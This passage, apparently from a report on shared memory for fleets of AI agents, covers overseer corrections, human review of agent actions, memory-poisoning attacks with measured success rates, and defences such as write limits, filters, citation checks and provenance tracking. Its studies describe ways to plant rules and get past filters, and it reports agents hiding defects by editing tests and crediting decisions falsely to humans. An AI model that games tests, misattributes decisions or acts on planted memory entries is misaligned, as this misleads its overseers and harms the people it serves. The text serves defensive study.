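If one person gives the same correction 20 times because of one fixed belief, the correlation is 1 and the confidence should stay at 0.22. Few organisations can measure these correlations, but they can count each person once, however often that person repeats the correction. They might also count a team once if its members learned the policy from the same handbook. Counting this way requires the memory to store who gave each correction, and it does not help against someone who controls several accounts.

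### A popular rule that was wrong

Repetition can mislead even when it doesn't all come from one person. The pagination rule described earlier, which made agents fetch only the first page of a list, was one of the best-supported rules in IBM's memory. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, IBM's account of building that memory, explains how the rule gained that support.

After each task, a language model wrote one to three short lessons about what to do differently next time. Many lessons were nearly the same, so the software grouped similar ones and had the model merge those that amounted to the same advice. Each merged rule had a support count, the number of lessons merged into it. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the model, 290 lessons became 191 rules.

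The pagination rule works only if the agent knows how many items a full page holds. The agent guessed too high, so it mistook the first page for the last and failed a task it had completed without the memory.

In IBM's system, the same model performed the tasks, wrote the lessons and merged them, so it could bring the same assumption to each one. Agreement among many tasks could therefore be less independent, and less safe to trust, than IBM's engineers had expected. A rule with a high support count was also included in more tasks, because the software always included rules with a count of three or more and selected only the rest by relevance.

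The engineers fixed the rule by hand. The new version tells the agent to set the page limit explicitly and keep requesting pages until one comes back empty, so the default no longer matters. The failed task then succeeded. The rise in the completion rate on the hardest tasks is weaker evidence, because it amounts to about four tasks and IBM treats differences of fewer than five as noise.

The original rule would probably have passed LiSA's formula too. The formula lowers a rule's confidence when someone reports a contradiction, but users could easily have missed this error. IBM's paper concludes that support is "evidence of generality, not of correctness", and advises against running a memory unattended without some signal of whether its rules are right or still current.

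Some systems look for that signal in results. In *CoMem* (2026), a lesson starts in one agent's private memory and moves to the shared one only after the agent has used it often enough and it has helped more than average. The system removes shared lessons whose scores stay low. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* describes a similar process in Bugbot, Cursor's code reviewer. Bugbot drafts candidate rules from programmers' reactions, replies and review comments, then evaluates them against new pull requests. It activates a rule as favourable evidence accumulates and can disable one that keeps attracting objections. Judging a rule by its results is better than counting how often people or agents propose it, but it works only if the measure of success detects the error. A system that counts a task as successful when nobody complains, for example, would have approved the pagination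 rule.

### What waiting costs

Waiting for more evidence also delays correct fixes. Suppose agents in the hypothetical fleet make the same mistake in 240 tasks a day and users report one mistake in 100. After the first report, an organisation that requires five reports will wait through about 400 more mistakes, or a little under two days, and one that requires 13 will wait through about 1,200. That may be acceptable if the mistake is a badly worded comment, but if it is deleting a customer's database, waiting for five reports could mean losing five databases.

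Some good rules will never be supported by more than one lesson. Of IBM's 191 rules, 144 each came from a single lesson. The 47 rules supported by at least two lessons raised DeepSeek-V3.2's completion rate by 5.9 percentage points, while the full set raised it by 9.5. The difference is about six tasks, just above IBM's noise level, but it suggests that an organisation will lose much useful advice if it ignores every correction it has heard only once.

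An urgent restriction can take effect across the fleet immediately and expire unless someone confirms it. If an overseer reports that agents are paying a fraudulent supplier, the software could block payments to that supplier for a day while a colleague checks. If the report is wrong, the supplier is paid a day late. A new permission should wait for confirmation, because an agent could use it to do something irreversible within minutes. The software must also tell restrictions from permissions, and some rules are both. For example, "Send all alerts to the new channel" sounds like a precaution, but it also stops alerts from reaching anyone who reads only the old channel.

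### When overseers disagree

Sooner or later, two overseers will give opposite corrections. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, describe a memory that stores both and chooses between them each time an agent needs one. In their example, one person wants an agent to report revenue as QRR and another as ARR, two measures of recurring revenue. When both rules are relevant to a task, the software follows an order of preference:

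1. If the person asking has given one of the conflicting rules, it uses that person's rule.
2. Otherwise, it uses the rule with more corrections behind it.
3. If neither has a majority, it uses no rule.

The software first merges rules that agree and replaces a person's earlier rule with their later one, so any remaining conflicts are between different people.

The first step works well for preferences, because each person gets the measure they asked for without having to persuade the other, but it works badly for facts and safety policies. If a programmer wrongly believes that test servers hold no customer data, the agent will follow that programmer's rule whenever the programmer asks, even if many colleagues have said otherwise. The first step would also let someone override an access policy by correcting an agent, which nobody should be able to do.

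The second step counts corrections rather than people. If Ana asks for QRR three times, and Ben and Carla each ask for ARR once, the agent will give QRR to a fourth colleague, even though two of the three wanted ARR. If each person were counted once, the colleague would get ARR.

When the agent applies no rule, it does whatever it would have done without the memory. That is a reasonable default for revenue measures, but when overseers disagree about whether an action needs confirmation, the agent should ask. Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested their system as a whole, so their results, covered in a later section, don't show how much the order of preference contributes.

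LiSA treats disagreement as a sign that the situations may differ, while Decision Context looks first at who is asking. Either approach can be right. One overseer may want early returns in authentication code and another may want nested error handling in a payment service, both with good reasons. A majority vote would then impose the wrong practice on one of them, so it makes sense to check for such a difference before counting votes.

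### How carefully people review agents' work

Approval seems the natural safeguard for corrections that are too risky to apply immediately and too rare to gather support, but it works only if the reviewer looks carefully. The 2025 and 2026 evidence on this is discouraging, though it concerns people reviewing agents' actions and code rather than rules for a shared memory.

Much of the code written by AI agents enters projects without a recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests written by agents in public repositories. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and humans took part in reviewing only about 16%, though people may have read some of the others without commenting. Programmers don't seem to neglect agents in particular. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, humans took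 part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's.

Reviewers may be saving their attention for riskier changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among projects that merge some work unreviewed, 69% of agents' test changes were merged without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. This may be a mistake, because the agents in Liang and colleagues' study hid defects by editing tests.

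People also often fail to reject dangerous requests that they do see. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic ran the study to support making that check the default, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

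In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since users may just want something else. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more with occasional, substantial proposals than with frequent, small ones. Reviewers could engage with a proposed fleet-wide rule more as they would with a plan, provided they don't receive dozens a day.

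The content of the request matters too. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name, but it has built that file from the raw invoice data. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

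| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Whether stating the consequence helped further is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The sessions were short and half of all requests were unsafe, so someone who sees one bad rule in 20 may be less alert than these reviewers were.

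These rates allow a rough estimate of what better information is worth. Suppose 1,000 corrections arrive and 50 are wrong. With a short description, reviewers would let through about 28 of the wrong ones and 871 of the right ones. With the consequence stated, they would let through 12 wrong ones and 815 right ones. Stating the consequence therefore stops about 15 more wrong rules but also blocks 56 more good ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong rule does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a good rule does good. For a rule in a shared memory, the stated consequence could be a line such as "This rule would have applied to 240 of yesterday's tasks, including 12 payments."

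### How many corrections to send for approval

People tend to stop reading approval requests that are frequent and uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. A memory that learns from approvals could therefore record a tired user's approval as support.

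One way to limit reviewer fatigue is to ask for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's view that only actions that are uncertain or have a larger impact should go to a person. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tried to calculate how many actions to send, using 125 coding actions and a simulated reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for a set number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. If that number is 25, sending all 125 actions lets 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions lets 42% through.

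The finding that approving less can be safer depends on an assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has measured in people. Anthropic's testers did get worse as requests accumulated, but they started well below the perfect reviewer Turan assumed. Turan also had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. One considered 87 of the 125 actions safe and another only 45, so an organisation should write down which corrections need approval instead of leaving it to each reviewer's judgment of risk.

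### Approval by timeout

Some products approve a correction automatically if nobody objects in time, as CodeRabbit does when a customer sets an approval delay. This avoids a growing backlog, but it treats silence as agreement, when the administrator may equally be on holiday or have too many requests.

A longer delay postpones this problem but does not fix it. If overseers make 40 corrections a day and the administrator can review 25, the other 15 will eventually take effect unread every day, whether the delay is three days or thirty. A longer delay also holds back the good corrections among them. CodeRabbit also lets administrators approve many learnings at once, which clears the queue, but the approved learnings may be as unread as those that take effect by timeout.

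Timeouts are reasonable for rules that the organisation would be willing to apply at once. For a code style rule, a few days for objections are better than none. For a rule that removes a check, the organisation should reverse the default, so that an unread correction applies only to the overseer's own agent until someone approves it for the others. That agent still improves, and the backlog becomes a list of rules that the fleet has yet to adopt. The administrator can first review the corrections that several people have made and those that would affect the most tasks.

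## Keeping planted corrections out of the shared memory

Approving a correction does little good if it did not come from the person named on it. A forged correction is one form of memory poisoning.

A shared correction memory is an attractive target because one write can reach every agent. *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, security guidance for AWS cloud customers, warns that with a single common pool, "one affected write becomes every agent's input". In the hypothetical fleet, one planted rule could affect 240 tasks a day without further work from the attacker.

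The entry also gains authority if it looks like a human correction, because agents are supposed to do what their overseers tell them. Some systems reinforce this. The bank agents in *Learning on the Job*, for example, were told not to contradict a rule based on a correction.

### Three stages

A poisoning attack must succeed at three stages. The software has to write the planted content to memory, retrieve it for a later task, and put it before an agent that then acts on it. The chance that it affects a given task is

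> chance written × chance retrieved once written × chance acted on once retrieved

If these are 50%, 40% and 50%, the attack affects 10% of tasks. Halving all three would cut that to 1.25%. But a stored entry can come up in thousands of tasks, so even a low rate can do a lot of harm.

Early work on such attacks includes AgentPoison (2024), which assumed the attacker could reach the memory directly, and MINJA (2025), which needed only conversations with the agent. Newer studies cover three kinds of attacker. An outsider has no account but can send an email or publish a page that an agent will read. An ordinary user can talk to an agent that turns conversations into shared lessons. A compromised agent inside a team can put false statements into the team's records.

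### Outsiders whose text an agent reads

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPBench, a set of 3,240 test attacks. In each one, an agent does a routine task involving a document, email or other material that contains a planted message. The researchers check whether the message has entered the agent's memory, then start a new session with a related request and see whether the agent follows the planted message.

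They tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B:

| Agent | Written to memory | Followed later, once written | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% | About 5% |
| Hermes | 67% | 65% | About 43% |

The last column shows the product of the two rates for each type of attack, averaged across types. The paper's overall "attack success rate" of 50.46% is much higher than the average of these figures because it counts every successful write, even if the agent didn't later follow it.

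Hermes saves information more readily than OpenClaw and puts its memory into the prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent decides to search for them. A fleet that pins its rules for all agents is closer to Hermes, because it skips the retrieval step where many of the attacks on OpenClaw probably failed.

Dash and colleagues also tested four defences against *prompt injection*, an attack in which outside text gives the model instructions. The best, PromptArmor, detected 68% of the memory attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of attacks with telltale wording or structure, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary information. Another, DataFilter, caught 23% of attacks and flagged 53% of harmless texts. After the researchers retrained or adapted three of the defences for memory poisoning, none of the three caught more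 than 62%.

A false statement about office procedure can look exactly like a true one, so a detector that examines only the text has little basis for telling them apart. MPBench measures how easily outside text gets into one agent's memory and changes that agent's behaviour, but it does not cover memories shared by several users.

The choice of memory system also matters. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, compared five of them by adding planted text to a single tool result and then letting the agent continue with ordinary tasks. In the main test, the agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna and worked through 93 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking or workplace chat:

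| Memory system | Written | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected by refined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 30% |

Mem0 has a language model extract facts from each session, which probably removes some planted text before storage. Graphiti almost always stored the planted text but retrieved it much less often. In one banking run, it stored an exact copy, but its search returned only related facts, without the planted text.

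The last column shows results after another model refined the text for each memory system. With Letta, this raised the retrieval rate only from 65% to 72%, but the rate at which the agent acted on the retrieved text rose from 24% to 64%. An operator who monitored only retrieval would have missed most of the increase.

The attacks were weaker when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, affecting at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. But with Memora, 45% of the runs included at least one affected task. A new fleet with a nearly empty memory may therefore be especially vulnerable to these attacks.

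Planted content also spread to new entries, much as a faulty rule can survive in records of the work done under it. In the tests with unrefined text, 13% to 32% of the tasks that retrieved planted content retrieved both the original and a later copy. Deleting only the original would have left the later copies in place, which makes it harder to remove planted content after an attack.

### Users who plant true lessons

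An attacker with an ordinary account may be able to plant harmful corrections without saying anything false. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studied lessons that are correct in the case they come from but harmful elsewhere. The agents read ten unusual cases in which a particular method was right, each with a warning about the consequences of not using it, and then wrote the harmful general rules themselves.

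In one example, the agent read about trips ruined by storms and concluded that it must check the weather before making any travel arrangements. It later did so before booking a flight to an indoor business meeting, which wasted only a little time and money. In a medical example, a rule to favour the most dangerous diagnosis led the agent to choose dengue fever when the right answer was chikungunya, a similar but usually less dangerous disease. Agents also overgeneralise without an attacker, but here someone chose the cases to cause it.

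Agents running on GPT-4o applied the planted lesson in 59% of school mathematics questions, 52% of medical questions and 72% of tasks involving software tools. The attack also harmed performance with a stronger model. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 scored 99% on the mathematics questions after learning from normal experience but 29% after the attack.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model audit the inputs and stored memories for harmful, false or illogical content. On mathematics, this brought the success rates of four older attacks to below 15%, but the new attack still succeeded 40% of the time. Two defences that questioned whether the lesson applied more widely did better, and storing the cases without turning them into rules also helped:

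| Defence | Mathematics | Medicine | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 52% | 72% |
| Store the cases and write no rules | 47% | 34% | 65% |
| Search for a wider range of cases before writing a rule | 37% | 27% | 46% |
| Have several agents debate the lesson first | 29% | 21% | 31% |

The debate worked best but still left about a fifth to a third of tasks affected. It also requires several extra model calls for each lesson.

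The attack had little effect when the planted cases were a small share of the examples the model was learning from. A fleet that writes rules from many people's sessions at once should therefore be safer than one that writes a rule after each conversation. Grouping sessions by type of task helps preserve a lesson's conditions, but it can undo this protection if the attacker picks a rare task, because the planted cases may then make up the whole group. An operator could require each group to include cases from at least two people before the software writes a shared rule.

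### A compromised agent inside the team

Many systems store records of successful work on the assumption that those records contain good advice. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested whether a malicious agent could exploit this assumption. Three agents, one of them malicious, discussed each question over two rounds and then voted. On up to three earlier questions, the malicious agent helped the team reach the right answer but added a false claim relevant to a later question. The software then stored the whole discussion as a success.

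The main tests used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, with 100 target questions in each of three sets. The table shows how often the team switched from the right answer to the wrong one that the attacker wanted:

| How the false claim reached the team | Reasoning | Common misconceptions | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The malicious agent stated it during the discussion | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| The team retrieved it from memory, with no malicious agent present | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
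| The team retrieved it and the malicious agent urged the others to apply it | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |

The false claim was far more persuasive when presented as part of a past success than as one agent's opinion. In one medical case, an honest agent acknowledged the evidence for the right answer but still followed the stored guidance. The same could happen with a forged human correction, though Ahn and Chang did not test one.

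Nearly every planted claim reached the memory because the team almost always answered the earlier question correctly. Checking a task's outcome cannot catch a false remark that didn't affect it. Storing only the part of a record that the result supports would remove some of these claims, but someone or something must decide which part that is.

Ahn and Chang also had an auditing agent read the discussions afterwards. If every attack it flagged had failed, the strongest attack's success rate would have fallen from 32.5% to 15.7% on reasoning questions, but only from 79.1% to 67.2% on medical ones. An auditor can rework a calculation, but it may be unable to check a specialised medical claim from the discussion alone.

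The attacker had some unrealistic advantages, since it knew the later question and had chosen the wrong answer in advance. With G-Memory, a more selective memory system, the attack succeeded 22% to 40% of the time. For a fleet, the comparison between a spoken claim and a stored one is more informative than any single success rate.

### Limiting who can write

The simplest defence is to stop agents from writing to the memory that the whole organisation reads. LangChain's *Memory*, documentation from a company that makes agent-building tools, recommends making shared policies read-only for agents and having application code write them. LangChain lets agents both read and write memory by default. *Memory* also advises giving each user a separate memory unless there is a specific reason to share, and requiring human approval before an agent writes to a shared one.

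A read-only store blocks all three kinds of attacker as long as the process that fills it is sound. But good corrections spread more slowly, because somebody must approve them and copy them into the store.

Organisations can also divide the memory and grant read and write rights separately. AWS recommends giving each agent a role with access to only the parts that agent needs. A support agent, for example, might read a shared store of product knowledge but write only to the current customer's section. The cloud service enforces these limits outside the model, so even an agent misled by planted text cannot write elsewhere.

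Suppose the hypothetical fleet's 200 agents work in ten teams of 20, each with its own memory. A planted rule that would have matched 240 tasks a day across the fleet now matches about 24. Good corrections also reach only a tenth of the agents unless someone shares them more widely.

AWS also suggests cryptographically signing sensitive entries and checking the signature each time an agent reads one. This detects changes made after the entry was stored, but a false entry that came in through the normal process will have a valid signature. An alarm on unusually frequent writes may catch some such attacks, though a single damaging entry would not trigger it.

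Write permissions can also fail to keep out planted corrections when agents act on people's behalf. An authorised programmer might ask an agent to summarise a web page that contains a planted rule. If the agent saves the rule, it uses the programmer's permissions, and the software may record the programmer as the source. Software should therefore accept a shared correction only from a message the overseer wrote, and track any untrusted text that influenced an entry.

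### Filtering at writing and retrieval

Where agents must be able to write to the shared memory, software can check each entry before storing it and again before an agent uses it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested both checks on simulated office assistants. The attacks were emails and calendar invitations containing plausible false information, such as a new address for a colleague. Without a defence, the assistants stored the planted content in about 98% of tests and acted on it in about 60%.

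The strictest filter on new memory entries has a language model score each one on seven points, including its potential for harm, its source and whether it contradicts other memories. A second model looks for signs that the entry manipulated the first. On GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this filter let through an average of 15% of the attacks. With another check at retrieval, fewer than 12% changed the assistant's behaviour. The filter depends heavily on the model, and it let through 77% of attacks on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The check at retrieval brought that rate down to 20%.

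The assistants stayed nearly as useful on most models, although Llama blocked many legitimate memories. Each entry also needs one or two extra model calls when it is written and more when it is retrieved.

A less strict version of the filter shows how easily a scoring rule can miss plausible false facts. It calculates risk as

> risk = type of entry × (1 − how identifiable the source is)

An instruction scores 1 for type and a fact scores 0, so a false fact gets a risk score of zero even if it comes from an unknown sender. On GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini, this version still let through at least 70% of the attacks.

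In a shared correction memory, however, most genuine corrections are instructions. The check at retrieval discards instructions unless they come from a trusted source, so whether a correction survives depends mainly on how the software labels its source. Torres and colleagues' scale gives the user's statements the most trust, which makes a correction forged in the overseer's name especially useful to an attacker.

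Attackers can also get past a filter by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 15% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 80%. The researchers tested only attackers who did not know about the defence. An organisation should therefore use filtering in addition to restricting write access, particularly for rules that remove a check.

### Checking an entry against the code

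GitHub, which hosts code repositories and sells a set of coding agents called Copilot, takes another approach. Its agents check a memory when they are about to use it. GitHub gives the example of a pull request that updates an API version number, which identifies a version of the interface between programs, in three files. The reviewing agent infers that the three numbers must always match and stores a memory with four parts:

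- the subject, which is keeping the API version synchronised
- the fact that the version must match in the client code, the server code and the documentation
- citations to the line in each file where the number appears
- the reason, which is that a mismatch can break integrations or cause subtle bugs

When an agent starts a new session, the software puts the repository's most recent memories in its prompt. The agent is instructed to check the lines each memory cites, in the version of the code it is working on, before applying that memory. If the lines support the memory, the agent can use it and renew its date. If they contradict it or no longer exist, the agent should store a corrected version. GitHub considered having a separate service clean up the memory on a schedule, but judged this more complex and expensive. In GitHub's tests, checking a few lines added no significant delay.

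GitHub tested the system against outdated and malicious entries by planting memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. In all the test cases, the agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and replaced the false memories with corrected ones. In separate trials, real developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it did not. That gain comes from the memory as a whole, so it does not show how much the citation checks contributed.

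The result is encouraging, but GitHub does not say how many cases it tested, and the planted memories were wrong in the way the check is designed to catch. A memory with accurate citations and a harmful conclusion would be a harder test. Even in GitHub's example, the three lines show that the version numbers match, but not that they have to match. The check also relies on the agent following its instructions, which agents do not always do.

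Write permissions add a second layer of protection. GitHub creates shared facts about a repository only in response to actions by people with write access, and agents can use those facts only in that repository. The check should reject a memory from an unmerged pull request unless the current code supports it. Unused memories expire after 28 days, but successful use can restart that period. A planted entry that passes the check and keeps being used could therefore last indefinitely.

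### Corrections that the code cannot confirm

Many corrections are about what people want, and the existing code may not show that, because overseers often correct an agent when they want something to change. In CodeRabbit's example, the team wants early returns in its authentication code instead of nested error handlers. If the existing code still uses nested handlers, checking the correction against that code would lead to a good correction being rejected.

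GitHub treats preferences differently. In May 2026 it added memories of users' preferences, such as how someone likes pull requests to be structured. *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026) describes these memories as following a person between repositories without affecting anyone else. They may quote the user directly, but the agent has no code to check them against and uses its "best judgment" about whether they still apply. A false preference can therefore mislead the agents working for that person, but it should not reach the rest of the team.

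Team policies are harder, because an organisation does want them to reach everyone. Microsoft's documentation for its VS Code editor advises teams to keep reviewed requirements in project documents or instruction files, where any change goes through the team's normal review. Agents can then check a remembered policy against the approved file. If a policy exists only in conversation, someone has to confirm it with the person responsible.

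A fleet operator could decide how far an entry may spread according to what can confirm it:

| Example | What could confirm it | Reach until confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| "The tests run with this command" | Running the command in a safe environment | Agents that can run the check themselves |
| "Put the summary first in my reports" | The user's own message | That user's agents |
| "This supplier has a new bank account" | A call to a number already on file | None |
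| "Billing changes no longer need a second reviewer" | The person responsible for the billing policy | None |

The confirmation must come through a channel the attacker does not control. Replying to the email that announced the new bank account would be worthless, because the attacker could answer. Even a genuine confirmation from the right person shows only that they gave the correction, so the organisation still has to decide whether the correction is a good one.

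Policies kept in reviewed files are also at risk if agents can change those files. VS Code has an experimental option that stores Copilot's memories in a file inside the repository. GitHub's memory settings and organisation policies do not apply to that file, and an agent can include it in the changes it commits. Because agents' pull requests often have no recorded review, a team that uses this option should require a person to approve every change to the memory file.

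## Recording where each rule came from

An organisation can confirm a team policy with the person responsible only if its memory records who that person is. It also needs this information to count each overseer once and to find the other rules that a mistaken overseer contributed. An item's *provenance* is the record of who or what it came from, when, and in what context.

Suppose an overseer tells one agent that the team has renamed a service. With invented details, a full record for the resulting rule could look like this:

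| Field | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Who gave the correction? | Dana Weiss, from the signed-in account that sent the message |
| Exact words | What did that person say? | "We've renamed billing-api to ledger-api. Use the new name in deployment scripts." |
| Task | What was the agent doing? | Agent 17 was writing a deployment script for the payments team on 30 November 2026 |
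| Writer | Who or what turned the words into a rule? | A language model, with its name and version |
| Approver | Who allowed other agents to read it? | Omar Haddad, who saw both the message and the rule |
| Scope | Where does it apply, and who may read it? | Deployment scripts in the payments repositories, all agents |
| Version | Which wording is this, and what changed? | Version 2. Version 1 covered every file, including old release notes |
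| Expiry | When must someone check it again? | 1 June 2027 |
| Parents | Which items did the writer work from? | Dana's message and version 1 |
| Readers | Which agents have received it? | A link to the retrieval log, which lists agents 3, 17 and 41 so far |

The overseer and the writer need separate fields because the person who gives a correction rarely types the stored rule. If a rule is wrong, the overseer's exact words show whether the overseer made the mistake or the model introduced it. Software designers can use existing terms for these relationships. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points to PROV-DM, a web standard for describing the history of data, which distinguishes between an item being derived from another and an agent acting on someone's behalf.

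The list of readers grows quickly, so it belongs in a separate log. In the hypothetical fleet, a rule that matches 240 tasks a day would add 1,200 lines in five days. Each line shows that an agent received the rule, not that it followed it.

### How the record gets lost

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* reports that an earlier version of IBM's memory software lost information when it merged similar rules. The merging step rebuilt each rule's details from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else. This removed the rule's support count, which the software used in choosing which rules to give an agent, and a tag, used by another team, that recorded how the software had generated the rule. The loss was not visible in the text of the rules.

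A separate bug counted a lesson twice whenever the model repeated that lesson's number within a merge. An automated code reviewer flagged it before any person did.

IBM now requires the support counts of the merged rules to add up to the number of original lessons every time the software runs. When 290 lessons became 191 rules, for example, the rules' counts had to total 290. The software reports the total before and after merging, and it keeps any lesson that the model left out. IBM also added a regression test to check that later code changes don't bring the bug back.

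A matching total doesn't prove that the record is intact. One lost lesson and one double-counted lesson would cancel out, and the total doesn't cover names or dates. An organisation could give every correction an identifier and check that each appears exactly once among the parents of the merged rules. Software could then look up the original correction's overseer, wording and task, even if a merge dropped them.

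A record can also be incomplete from the start. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that the sources a writer cites may cover only part of the history behind a memory, so its auditing method searches the earlier history before treating a memory as unsupported. Likewise, if a cited message does not justify a rule, a reviewer should read the surrounding conversation before deleting the rule.

### A decision credited to the wrong person

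False attribution can be worse than a missing name. In *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, Philip Ward (2026) describes seeing a line close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way" in a working agent's reasoning. Ward had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. An earlier agent had apparently put the claim in a shared document without naming itself. Ward stopped the working agent, which then corrected the document. He says this has happened a few times and that he cannot tell how often he has missed it.

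Ward suspects habit rather than an attack. Agents habitually describe joint work with phrases such as "we decided" and "you approved", and some of these end up in the shared store. In his experience, an agent that reads a human's name next to a decision stops questioning it, even when the decision is clearly bad. One person's account is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it suggests that a bad rule can escape scrutiny when it is falsely attributed to a human.

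The safest remedy is to have software fill in the overseer field instead of the model. The software can copy the name from the signed-in account and link it to the original message. If there is no such message, the field stays empty, even if the text of the rule names an overseer. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that runs on the user's own computer and applies the same principle to everything its agent does. Software logs each action it observes, so the log doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

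### Tracing a rule through its ancestors

An accurate writer field does not show what the writer had been reading. If a programmer asks an agent to summarise a web page and the agent saves a rule planted in it, the record correctly names the agent as the writer and the programmer as the person it was working for, but omits the page.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, describe a system that keeps the connection to the page. It works in six steps:

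1. Software creates a record for each memory entry, including its writer, the time, a trust label and the earlier entries it may have come from. It also stores *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if the data changes, of the source material and the prompt.
2. The software signs the record with a private key belonging to the writer. When an agent later retrieves the entry, the software checks the signature and discards the entry if the check fails.
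3. The software adds a fingerprint of the entry to a log that only ever grows. Deleting an entry adds a line that names it and gives the reason, so nobody can quietly rewrite the history.
4. The software links each new entry to the earlier entries that were in the prompt. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1, which estimates how strongly the earlier entry influenced the new one.
5. The new entry takes the least trusted label among its strongly linked parents.
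6. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, the software checks the labels of the entries behind it. If any entry is untrusted, the software can refuse the action or ask the user.

The hashes can confirm that a saved message is the original, but they cannot reproduce it, so the organisation still has to keep the overseer's messages.

The labels run from 0 for trusted material to 3 for outside text. With τ as the threshold for a strong link, the rule in step 5 is

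> label of new entry = highest label among parents whose link weight is above τ

Suppose the web page has label 3, the agent's summary has a link of weight 0.9 to it, and τ is 0.3. The summary then also gets label 3, even though the agent's signature on it is valid. A rule that another agent writes from the summary inherits the label too, if the rule's link to the summary is also strong.

Ouyang and Hou first tested the system on three scripted attacks, without a language model:

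| Defence | Entry from an unregistered writer | Poisoned entry saved under a registered writer | Outside text that the agent rewrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Signatures and log only | Blocked | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Full system | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Signatures alone don't stop the last two attacks because the signature is genuine in both. These tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often it would stop a real attacker.

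There is less evidence from live models. In one test, an agent summarised an outside document and used the summary in a later session. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 runs and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With the full system, neither model took it in any run. However, seeing no failures in 20 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate as high as 16%.

Blocking an attack can leave the user's task unfinished. On six banking tasks, with an agent set up to trust whatever its tools returned, the attack succeeded every time without a defence and never with the full system. The agent completed only two of the six tasks when the software refused the harmful payment, and four when the software replaced the attacker's payment details with those on a trusted bill.

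The overhead is small. Writing an entry takes about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking and labelling eight retrieved entries takes about 0.7, while a call to a large language model typically takes hundreds. These times exclude the extra model call to estimate the weight of each link. The version in the scripted tests avoids that call by giving every entry in the prompt a weight of 1, so it labels a rule untrusted even if the model ignored the outside text. In a fleet whose agents read web pages all day, much of the memory could end up with that label.

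### Where the trace breaks

Estimating the weights reduces this over-labelling, but it makes paraphrase harder to trace. Ouyang and Hou tested a chain in which an agent rewrites outside text five times. They set the first link at 0.9 and made each later link 70% as strong as the one before:

| Rewrite | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link weight | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

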